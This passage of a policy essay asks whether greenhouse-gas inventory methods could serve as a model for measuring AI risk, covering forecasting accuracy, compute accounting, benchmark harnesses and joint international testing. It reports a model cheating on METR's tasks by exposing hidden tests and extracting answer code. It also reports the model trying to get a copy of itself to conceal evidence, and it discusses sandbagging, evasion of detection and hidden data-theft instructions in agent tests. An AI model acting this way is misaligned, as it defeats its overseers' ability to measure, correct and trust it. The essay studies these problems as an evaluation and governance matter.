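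Inventory compilers can safely concentrate on the key categories because these make up 95 percent of a total that covers nearly all sources. Analysts of AI risk can rank the scenarios they have thought of, but they don't know what share of the total risk those scenarios make up.

Suppose the listed scenarios have a combined yearly probability of 0.1 percent, and a government prepares for the most likely ones, which account for 95 percent of that probability. If an unlisted scenario is as likely as all the listed ones together, the government has covered less than half of the risk, and its table would not show this. An unlisted source of emissions, such as the SF6 source near Heilbronn, still releases gas that instruments may detect, but a scenario that nobody has imagined may leave no trace until it happens.

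These models can account for such cases with a "leak" term, which covers causes outside the model. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity and acknowledges that it has not included every path, so its result is closer to a lower bound. According to Jackson and colleagues, the same may be true of many current methods. A lower bound can help a government choose between safeguards, but it can't show that the risk is below a ceiling, as a treaty that set one would require.

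*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has. It proposes moving events out of the last group by having one team write detailed stories of disasters and another, made up of insurance specialists, estimate their likelihood and cost. The teams would repeat this regularly, working independently so that the people who wrote a story would not also decide how probable it was.

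The US government already does something like this for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta, with the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind specified. Carpenter and colleagues also expect detailed scenarios to reduce some fears, because spelling out the steps shows how many things would have to go right for the attacker. But the process adds scenarios one at a time and can't show how many are still missing.

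A government can also identify a risk but prepare for the wrong version of it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The plans did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. Britain's risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years.

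Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible, instead of ranking them by likelihood, and then asking which government powers and skills would help in many of them. In a small pilot, coordination within government and joint action with other countries came near the top under most of the ranking rules they tried. That result is weak evidence, because the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The approach doesn't need a risk total, but without one, states can't use it to check whether they are below an agreed level of risk.

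### Stages that go wrong together

The 54-fold range applies if the three errors are independent. But if experts have underestimated how well an AI system writes malicious software, they have probably also underestimated how well it helps that software avoid detection. With a correlation of one half between each pair of errors on the logarithmic scale, the range would be about 280-fold. If the errors were perfectly correlated, it would be 1,000-fold, and the yearly probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 32.

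Correlated inputs are a smaller problem for emissions inventories, where, for example, three kinds of manure storage may share one count of cows. Analysts of AI risk have no such simple list of shared inputs. Five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45, and somebody has to estimate the correlation for each pair. Most models set these correlations to zero, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified".

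SaferAI's method avoids the crudest version of this mistake. The experts estimate each stage on the assumption that the attacker has got through the previous one, and each run of the calculation uses one expert's numbers throughout. But the method leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, AI barely helps, and 10 gangs each make one attempt with a 1 percent chance of success. In the second, AI helps a lot, and 100 gangs each make one attempt with a 10 percent chance. The expected number of successes is 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second, an average of about 5. Multiplying the average number of gangs, 55, by the average chance of success, 5.5 percent, gives only about 3.

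An AI system might score poorly because the testers did not try hard enough to draw out its abilities, or because it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The probabilities that experts had attached to its score would then be too low at every stage. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other input to a risk model that included it.

### Estimates that change what people do

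Publishing an estimate of AI risk can change the risk, whereas publishing last year's coal emissions doesn't change how much coal a country burned. If a government publishes a 5 percent risk of an AI-assisted attack next year, companies may strengthen their safeguards and hospitals may repair their networks. If no attack follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have prevented the attack. A low estimate could raise the risk by encouraging companies to release systems sooner.

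Attackers also look for another way in when defenders block the stage that a study identified as decisive. Most current models describe one attack against one set of defences. SaferAI's cyber study leaves out defenders' use of AI, partly because its researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Analysts can add reactions on both sides, but each one requires more numbers that nobody has measured.

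The "with measures" projections in the climate reports suggest a partial solution, because a reader knows which policies they assume. A government could likewise estimate AI risk on the assumption that today's safeguards remain in place. The assumption would be clear, but outcomes could test the estimate only if the safeguards did remain in place, and a worrying estimate is a reason to change them. A government rewarded for reducing the risk could also inflate the estimate to make its reductions look larger, as it could with a forest baseline.

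### Scoring forecasts that come due

Many of the inputs can be checked within a year or two, which is the best answer to these objections. Forecasters can predict when an AI system will pass a test of dangerous capability, how many attacks of a given type security companies will record, or how often testers will get past a system's safeguards, provided the test conditions stay the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent contests on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a public record of who was accurate.

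SaferAI's researchers similarly hope to publish predictions before other teams run experiments that compare how well people carry out attacks with and without AI. They also think one of their models predicts a large enough rise in extortion attacks per gang for security companies to notice. If there were no rise, the model would need revising, but a rise would be harder to interpret because AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

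The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 10 percent to an event that happens scores 0.81, and someone who gives it 90 percent scores 0.01. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on two benchmarks, including a set of difficult mathematics problems called MATH. They expected the best system to solve about 13 percent of the problems by mid-2022, but it solved about 50 percent. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters again underestimated progress in the follow-up contest for 2023.

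In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 80 specialists in AI and other dangerous technologies and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. When the institute scored the first questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it that July, so the groups' Brier scores on that question were 0.95 and 0.84. On the MATH benchmark, the superforecasters had given a 9 percent chance to the result that occurred, and the specialists 21 percent.

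It is less clear who forecasts AI best. The institute's specialists did better than its superforecasters on these questions, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's subjects. Accounts of Steinhardt's contests conflict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* ranks Steinhardt's own predictions and those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, above those of the professional superforecasters, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

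These results are relevant to one part of a catastrophe estimate. In the three-stage example, suppose the experts gave the first stage 10 percent because they expected dangerous AI systems to remain rare for years. If the correct figure was 50 percent, the yearly probability is 1 in 200, not 1 in 1,000. But a mathematics score doesn't help predict whether anyone will attempt an attack or whether it will succeed, and AI systems can improve on benchmarks for years without a similar rise in harm.

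The scores also can't show whether anyone is good at judging very small probabilities. Testing a forecaster's "1 in 1,000" would take thousands of comparable events, and catastrophes are too rare for that. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent. The specialists were less wrong about AI progress, but that is weak grounds for preferring their figure, because the institute found little relationship between individuals' accuracy on the early questions and their beliefs about the long-term risks. Someone whose low figure rested on slow progress has a reason to raise it, while someone who expected fast progress and effective safeguards does not.

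## Which AI quantities states could count and review together

Nobody can check an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe against events, but some of the data behind such an estimate already exist. Developers know how much computing power they used to train an AI model, testers have its scores, and companies and newspapers have records of accidents. States could put these data into common tables and question one another's entries, as they do with greenhouse-gas inventories. Four quantities look most suitable: the computing power used in training, test results obtained under fixed conditions, incidents, and the results of attempts to get past a system's safeguards.

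### What each country could report

Training compute is the number of calculations that a developer's chips perform while building a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A compiler could estimate it much as she estimates emissions from coal:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

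In a hypothetical training run, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 90 days at 40 percent of capacity and perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). This total can be checked against the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. For the most common design, training takes about 6 operations per adjustable number in the model for each fragment of text it reads. A model with 10¹² such numbers, trained on 10¹³ fragments, also takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Inventory compilers similarly check their carbon dioxide figures against a separate estimate based on the country's total fuel supply.

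The developer and the cloud company that rents out the chips hold the records, but the electricity supplier will also notice the run. It uses about 60 gigawatt-hours if each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The supplier can't tell whether the chips were training one large model or serving millions of customers.

Several governments have set thresholds for training compute, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. A US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and proposed treaties would set thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. The invented run, at 6 × 10²⁵, is above the EU threshold and below the US one. Specialists disagree about whether to count only the main training run or later work on the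 model as well. If the developer uses another 5 × 10²⁵ on later training and this is counted, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above both thresholds.

The bigger objection is that compute is a poor guide to danger. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but this is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less. Some of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues review would revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

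Tests of the finished model measure the danger more directly, but their results are harder to interpret. Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer exam questions about viruses and still be unable to guide an amateur through laboratory work. He suggests working backwards from an experiment that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a weapon with the model's help.

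AI incidents, like emissions, have already happened, but nobody counts them reliably. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led report from the World Internet Conference, cites an OECD monitor whose yearly count rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor works from news reports, so some of the increase must come from wider use of AI and from journalists' greater interest in it. Still, it is encouraging that a Chinese-led group was willing to use the OECD's count, since China isn't a member.

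Safeguard tests measure how often a system refuses harmful requests, or how long specialists need to get around its refusals. Developers run most of these tests and choose which results to publish.

Tiers for the four quantities might look like this:

| Quantity | Default method | National method | Direct testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimate from the model's published size | Developer's declaration, checked against chip purchases and electricity use | Inspectors read the data centre's logs |
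| Test results | Scores that others have published | A government institute runs a standard test and records every setting | Specialists draw out the model's best performance, with safeguards switched off |
| Incidents | Count of news reports | Compulsory reports from companies, under one definition | Investigators reconstruct events from the system's logs |
| Safeguards | Share of a fixed list of harmful requests that the system refuses | The same list in national languages, with local additions | Specialists spend a fixed number of hours trying to get past them |

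A government without its own testers could fill in the whole first column. The default could assume the worse outcome, as Kyoto's adjustments did.

States would also have to decide which country reports each model. If a Californian company trains a model in Norway and sells it to a bank in Kenya, all three governments could report it, or each could leave it to the others. Greenhouse-gas inventory rules already settle which country counts diesel bought in Luxembourg and burned in Germany. For AI, any rule that assigns each model to a single country's report would work.

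Companies already fill in a common form on AI risk management, and the resulting reports show why fixed tables matter. The OECD runs the form for the G7, a group of rich democracies. It has 39 open questions on how a company manages risk, with no set format or length for the answers. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, examined the 24 reports submitted by November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen companies described company-wide practices, one described a particular model, and ten mixed the two. Bogen and colleagues credit the loose format with attracting organisations from tiny firms to telephone operators, but it left readers unable to compare the reports. The greenhouse-gas inventory system instead attracted a wide membership by using tiers, which let countries use different methods to fill in the same table.

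### One model, two scores, one day

Test results need a more detailed protocol than the other three quantities, as two cases from 2026 show. The first is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and they score better for using fewer moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first gave it to about 500 members of the public to find out how many moves people need.

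In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, a new model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. It used two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it sees, which tools it has and what it remembers. The standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the percentage scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that determines how long the model thinks:

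| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The effort setting makes a large difference under the standard harness and almost none under OpenAI's. The model did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

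Many news reports compared the 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 7.8 percent came from the standard harness. TNW, a technology news site that had made the same mistake, gives the proper comparison as 62.7 against 7.8 in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is still a large gain, but it is 55 points instead of 92. Inventory compilers avoid this error by recalculating past years whenever they change a method. Two months earlier, OpenAI itself had shown how much the method mattered to GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

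ARC Prize considers both figures valid for different questions and now publishes them side by side. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies or years. I think the higher figure matters more for estimating danger, because a criminal won't limit himself to the plainest set-up. But it is less stable. According to TNW, the chip company Nvidia built a harness that let another company's model, Claude Opus 5, clear every level, up from a score of 30.2 percent. A government that had reported 30.2 percent would have had to revise its entry even though the model hadn't changed.

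OpenAI also revised five figures in its launch announcement after publishing it. The reported rate at which Astra makes things up went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. One specialist told *Fortune* that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a number. Greenhouse-gas inventory rules have for years required governments to explain their revisions in this way.

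### When a model breaks the rules of the test

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted the source code that held the expected answer.

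Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If the testers count the cheating as failure, it succeeds 30 percent of the time, and its time horizon is below 32 hours. If they count it as success, the rate is 70 percent and the time horizon is longer. If they discard the four, it is 50 percent and the time horizon is exactly 32 hours. METR's real results spread much more widely:

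| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon, hours | 95 percent interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Success | Over 270 | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. After discarding the cheating attempts, METR had no data for several of the longest tasks, which determine the estimate.

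Each rule is defensible. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but counting the theft as failure could understate its ability, since it may have been able to. Counting it as success credits the model with software skills it never used, though getting round the rules is also a skill that matters when estimating danger. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied that the model was not far ahead of others.

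METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two governments could follow the same scoring rule and still get different results. A common protocol would have to fix both the instructions and the scoring rule, and would preferably require results under the other scoring rules too. Governments handled methane similarly, by requiring one conversion factor and allowing countries to report a supplementary total.

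### Three joint exercises

Ten governments have begun to work on such protocols together. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

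The American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out a first exercise in the weeks before the founding meeting. Each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on the same public sets of questions, and they met every week to compare notes. Their results, published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), still differed:

| Institute | School mathematics, percent correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
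|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In mathematics, Singapore's score was at first 6.5 points below that of the United States, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes shared their code, read one another's transcripts, and traced the differences to how each program extracted the answer from the model's text and to the limit on answer length. In reading comprehension, the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions.

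The ranges after the figures cover only random variation, so they are much too narrow for comparing institutes. The British and American reading scores are 9.4 points apart, yet neither range extends more than half a point either way. This exercise was also an easy case, with a public model, public questions and a test so simple that most good models score near the top. Exchanging code did more than choosing the same test to bring the mathematics results closer together.

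The second exercise, in 2025, tested whether models that behave safely in English also do so in other languages. According to the institutes' *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Each institute then had people read the answers in its own languages and check the marks given by another AI model. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan and the United Kingdom as joint leaders with Singapore.

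The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other covered hacking. For the first part, the institutes assembled 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks, translated them from English into eight languages, and gave them to two agents. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved if an agent agreed to send someone's money to a stranger.

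The institutes had to decide what counts as passing. An agent passes a malicious task only by refusing it outright. In a harmless task where a file contains a hidden instruction to steal data, it passes by ignoring the instruction, and refusing the whole task is a failure. Two AI judges and human readers then marked each attempt, and the institutes calculated how often they disagreed:

discrepancy rate = tasks on which judge and human disagree ÷ tasks that the human could judge

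If people can't judge 5 of 100 tasks and disagree with the AI judge on 19 of the other 95, the disagreement rate is 19 ÷ 95, or 20 percent. This rate would be useful for states to share, because a country that relied on the AI judge would know roughly how far to trust it. The institutes said they wanted to improve methods, not to rank models.

The Singaporean and Korean institutes designed a stricter check for *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They agreed on the agent's main features and the marking criteria, but each built its own test environment to see whether that changed the findings. The 12 tasks were routine office work, such as helping a new employee get started. Scientists used a similar check on German SF6 emissions, with a second team running a different weather model.

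An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the documented roles of all ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, went from marking answers to writing new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but no document shows it running a model. Many countries that are now competent at inventories began in a similar position, relying on foreign consultants and default emission factors. But a Kenyan inventory compiler with the IPCC Guidelines and the fuel statistics can redo the whole calculation on a spreadsheet, while an AI tester needs access to the model and the computers to run it.

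### The network and the IPCC task force

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. It is the nearest thing AI testing has to the IPCC Guidelines, and its advice on the problems above is sound. It says testers should always score answers in the same way, but whether they should also fix the instructions and settings depends on the test's purpose, since a model may need instructions written for it to perform at its best. Testers should adjust those instructions on one set of questions and report results from another. They should also record the model's version, the company serving it, the reasoning effort and whether its safeguards were on. To deal with cheating, the network recommends cutting off internet access and scanning the transcripts, but it sets no rule for scoring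 the affected runs.

The guidance covers only tests that a computer marks. The network left out tests of agents and safeguards, experiments on whether AI helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. It plans to work on agents next. The guidance also leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test is good practice, and a default tier depends on the answer. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a French proposal that testers with little money start with light tests and go deeper only where these show something. Inventory compilers similarly reserve the demanding methods for key categories.

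The IPCC's task force and the network both write methods without the power to impose them. But the task force writes for states with a duty to report, while the network writes mainly for independent testers. No treaty requires the network's members to submit results, and no conference turns its advice into rules. Its guidance also contains no default values, so a government that can't test has nothing to report.

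It issued its first guidance 20 months after its founding, while the IPCC Guidelines took four years from the Paris experts' meeting of 1991. It has also been smaller, with ten members, compared with the 47 countries whose experts helped write the 2019 Refinement.

China's absence from the network is a larger gap than the numbers alone show, because Chinese companies are the main competitors of the American ones. China was a party to the Convention from the start, and Chinese experts reviewed rich countries' inventories long before anyone reviewed China's. The network's politics make a similar arrangement difficult. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency whose AI centre founded the network, lists the wish to "counter authoritarian influence" among the purposes of taking part. The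 World Internet Conference's report calls for a global system centred on the United Nations. An institute in Beijing could do the technical work, and its director helped lead that report, as did a researcher from the University of Cambridge.

### Sending in a review team

If states agreed to check one another's entries with teams modelled on those that review inventories, a team reviewing a new American model would need material to examine. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model, a version without safeguards, the unedited text of the model's reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

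In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR says the staff checked only for secrets and that it changed no conclusions at their request. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Reviewers of greenhouse-gas inventories must also keep secrets, but the secretariat publishes their report even if the government dislikes it. An AI review could have the same rule if governments first gave themselves the power to open a company's systems to foreign reviewers.

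Secrecy would be a bigger problem for AI tests than it is for nitric acid factories. Inventories follow the principle that an outsider should be able to repeat the calculation. But if testers publish their questions, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, which would make the scores a poor measure of what the models can do. The network advises keeping some questions private, and the Canadian institute argues for openness about methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. Reviewers would have to see the private questions but keep them from the public, so other states would rely more on trust in the reviewers than they do for cattle emissions.

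A team that only tested the model would also miss part of the danger. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected and reported its model's misbehaviour. But if a later model appeared to behave better, it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary tests before release can't distinguish real improvement from concealment, and that doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems. The closest equivalent in inventory reviews is a visit to the office that compiles the inventory, which Paris Agreement rules let many countries decline.

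States would also have to find enough reviewers, which the Convention has trouble doing even for inventories. At least six of the network's ten members have run models in a joint exercise, including the European Union (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Australia drew on its universities and small specialist companies for help. Adan and colleagues write that independent testers must be free to judge and publish, able to run and repeat the tests, and secure enough to continue over time. Few organisations meet all three conditions, since many testers depend on free access or computing credits from the companies they test.

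The rule against reviewing one's own country would cause more trouble for AI than it does for emissions. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so the rule would exclude many of the best-qualified experts from the reviews that matter most. Americans could review Chinese models and vice versa, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months, and a reviewer who sees how a rival's model works could help close it. Testers from Singapore, Britain or Kenya would cause less suspicion, but their states have few leading models to offer for review in exchange.

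The last difficulty is that an AI test may stop separating good models from bad ones within a year. METR's tasks were already too short for GPT-5.6 Sol if its cheating counted as success, and ARC Prize is planning to replace a test that people had hoped would remain hard for longer. Governments could wait nine years to make the 2006 IPCC Guidelines compulsory for rich countries because burning a tonne of coal gives off the same amount of gas each decade.

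The IPCC's remedies for changes of method would help here. Testers can link old and new tests by a ratio, as inventory compilers do. They can also run the new test on earlier models, but only if companies keep those models available, and companies often withdraw them. Requiring companies to preserve old models for testing would be cheap, and without that requirement states couldn't recalculate past results. States would also need to let a technical body replace tests within months, without waiting for a yearly conference.

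### Proposals that borrow from the climate regime

Some plans for international AI agreements copy the Convention. A framework convention sets out general aims and institutions and leaves the numbers to later agreements, as the 1992 treaty left binding cuts to Kyoto. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan for a framework convention on AI by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others. Under that plan, only a joint international laboratory could develop AI systems above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop systems above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. Those levels are qualitative, so states would still need a way to agree that a model had reached one.

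Scholefield and colleagues would begin with a compute threshold instead. Developers above it would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national institutes could order them to stop if the risk was unacceptable. The existing network has no comparable power. Still, their plan sensibly starts with compute, which is easy to count, and uses it to determine which developers to audit.

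A framework convention can require comparable methods before anyone has written them, as the 1992 climate treaty did. The objection is that this can be slow, since it took 32 years from that treaty until nearly all its members were due to report in the same tables.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the best-known AI research conference, run a process modelled on the IPCC's. Governments and organisations nominate IPCC authors, and a bureau chooses among them for expertise and balance. The chosen authors reach agreement by discussion, without voting, and where they can't agree they state the disagreement in standard terms for likelihood. Bommasani expects critics to object that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is not their business. He also discusses a third objection, that AI companies fund much of the conference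 and supply many of its participants. Another limitation is that the plan concerns what scientists conclude, whereas common estimates would need shared methods like those the IPCC's task force writes.

The most literal borrowing from climate policy is a market in computing power. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes that a regulator cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers can trade. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, lower for safer companies so that they pay less. With a multiplier of 0.8, the invented run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need permits for 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and with 1.5 it would need permits for 9 × 10²⁵. Christoph notes that emissions under the EU's carbon market have fallen by about 47 percent.

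Christoph says that a regulator can verify compute much as it can measure carbon at the smokestack. Coal is a better comparison, because countries count it by what they buy. He also acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that developers could split a large run into smaller ones to stay below the line, and that monitoring could turn into surveillance. I would add that the multiplier brings back the trouble with test scores. A company wants the highest score it can get at a launch, but it would want the lowest if a high score on a test of dangerous ability raised the price of its permits. The two harnesses show how much room it would have to choose its score.

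The deeper objection to treating compute like carbon is that a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, while the same amount of compute can produce a weather forecaster or a system that writes malicious software. Finke, writing about when states that had limited AI development should relax the limits, describes a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability that also applies to measurement. A date or a quantity of compute is easy to verify but a poor measure of the risk. The judgement of an expert council might be more accurate, but states could reject it because they weigh unemployment, accidents and extinction differently, or are more or less cautious than the council. He therefore considers asking experts narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a listed technical problem.

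In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of two newer forums that include both the United States and China, at least formally. Its 40 members summarise existing research every year. Its mandate resembles that of the scientists who write the IPCC's assessments, and does not include writing measurement methods. Bommasani, whose paper predates the panel, added a note that the panel's function was unclear and that its role might be in jeopardy after remarks by President Trump that September.

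The other forum is between the United States and China. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and the American announcement included a channel for reporting AI incidents. Officials who use such a channel have to decide which events to report, so they may need a shared definition of an incident before their governments agree on how to measure anything else.
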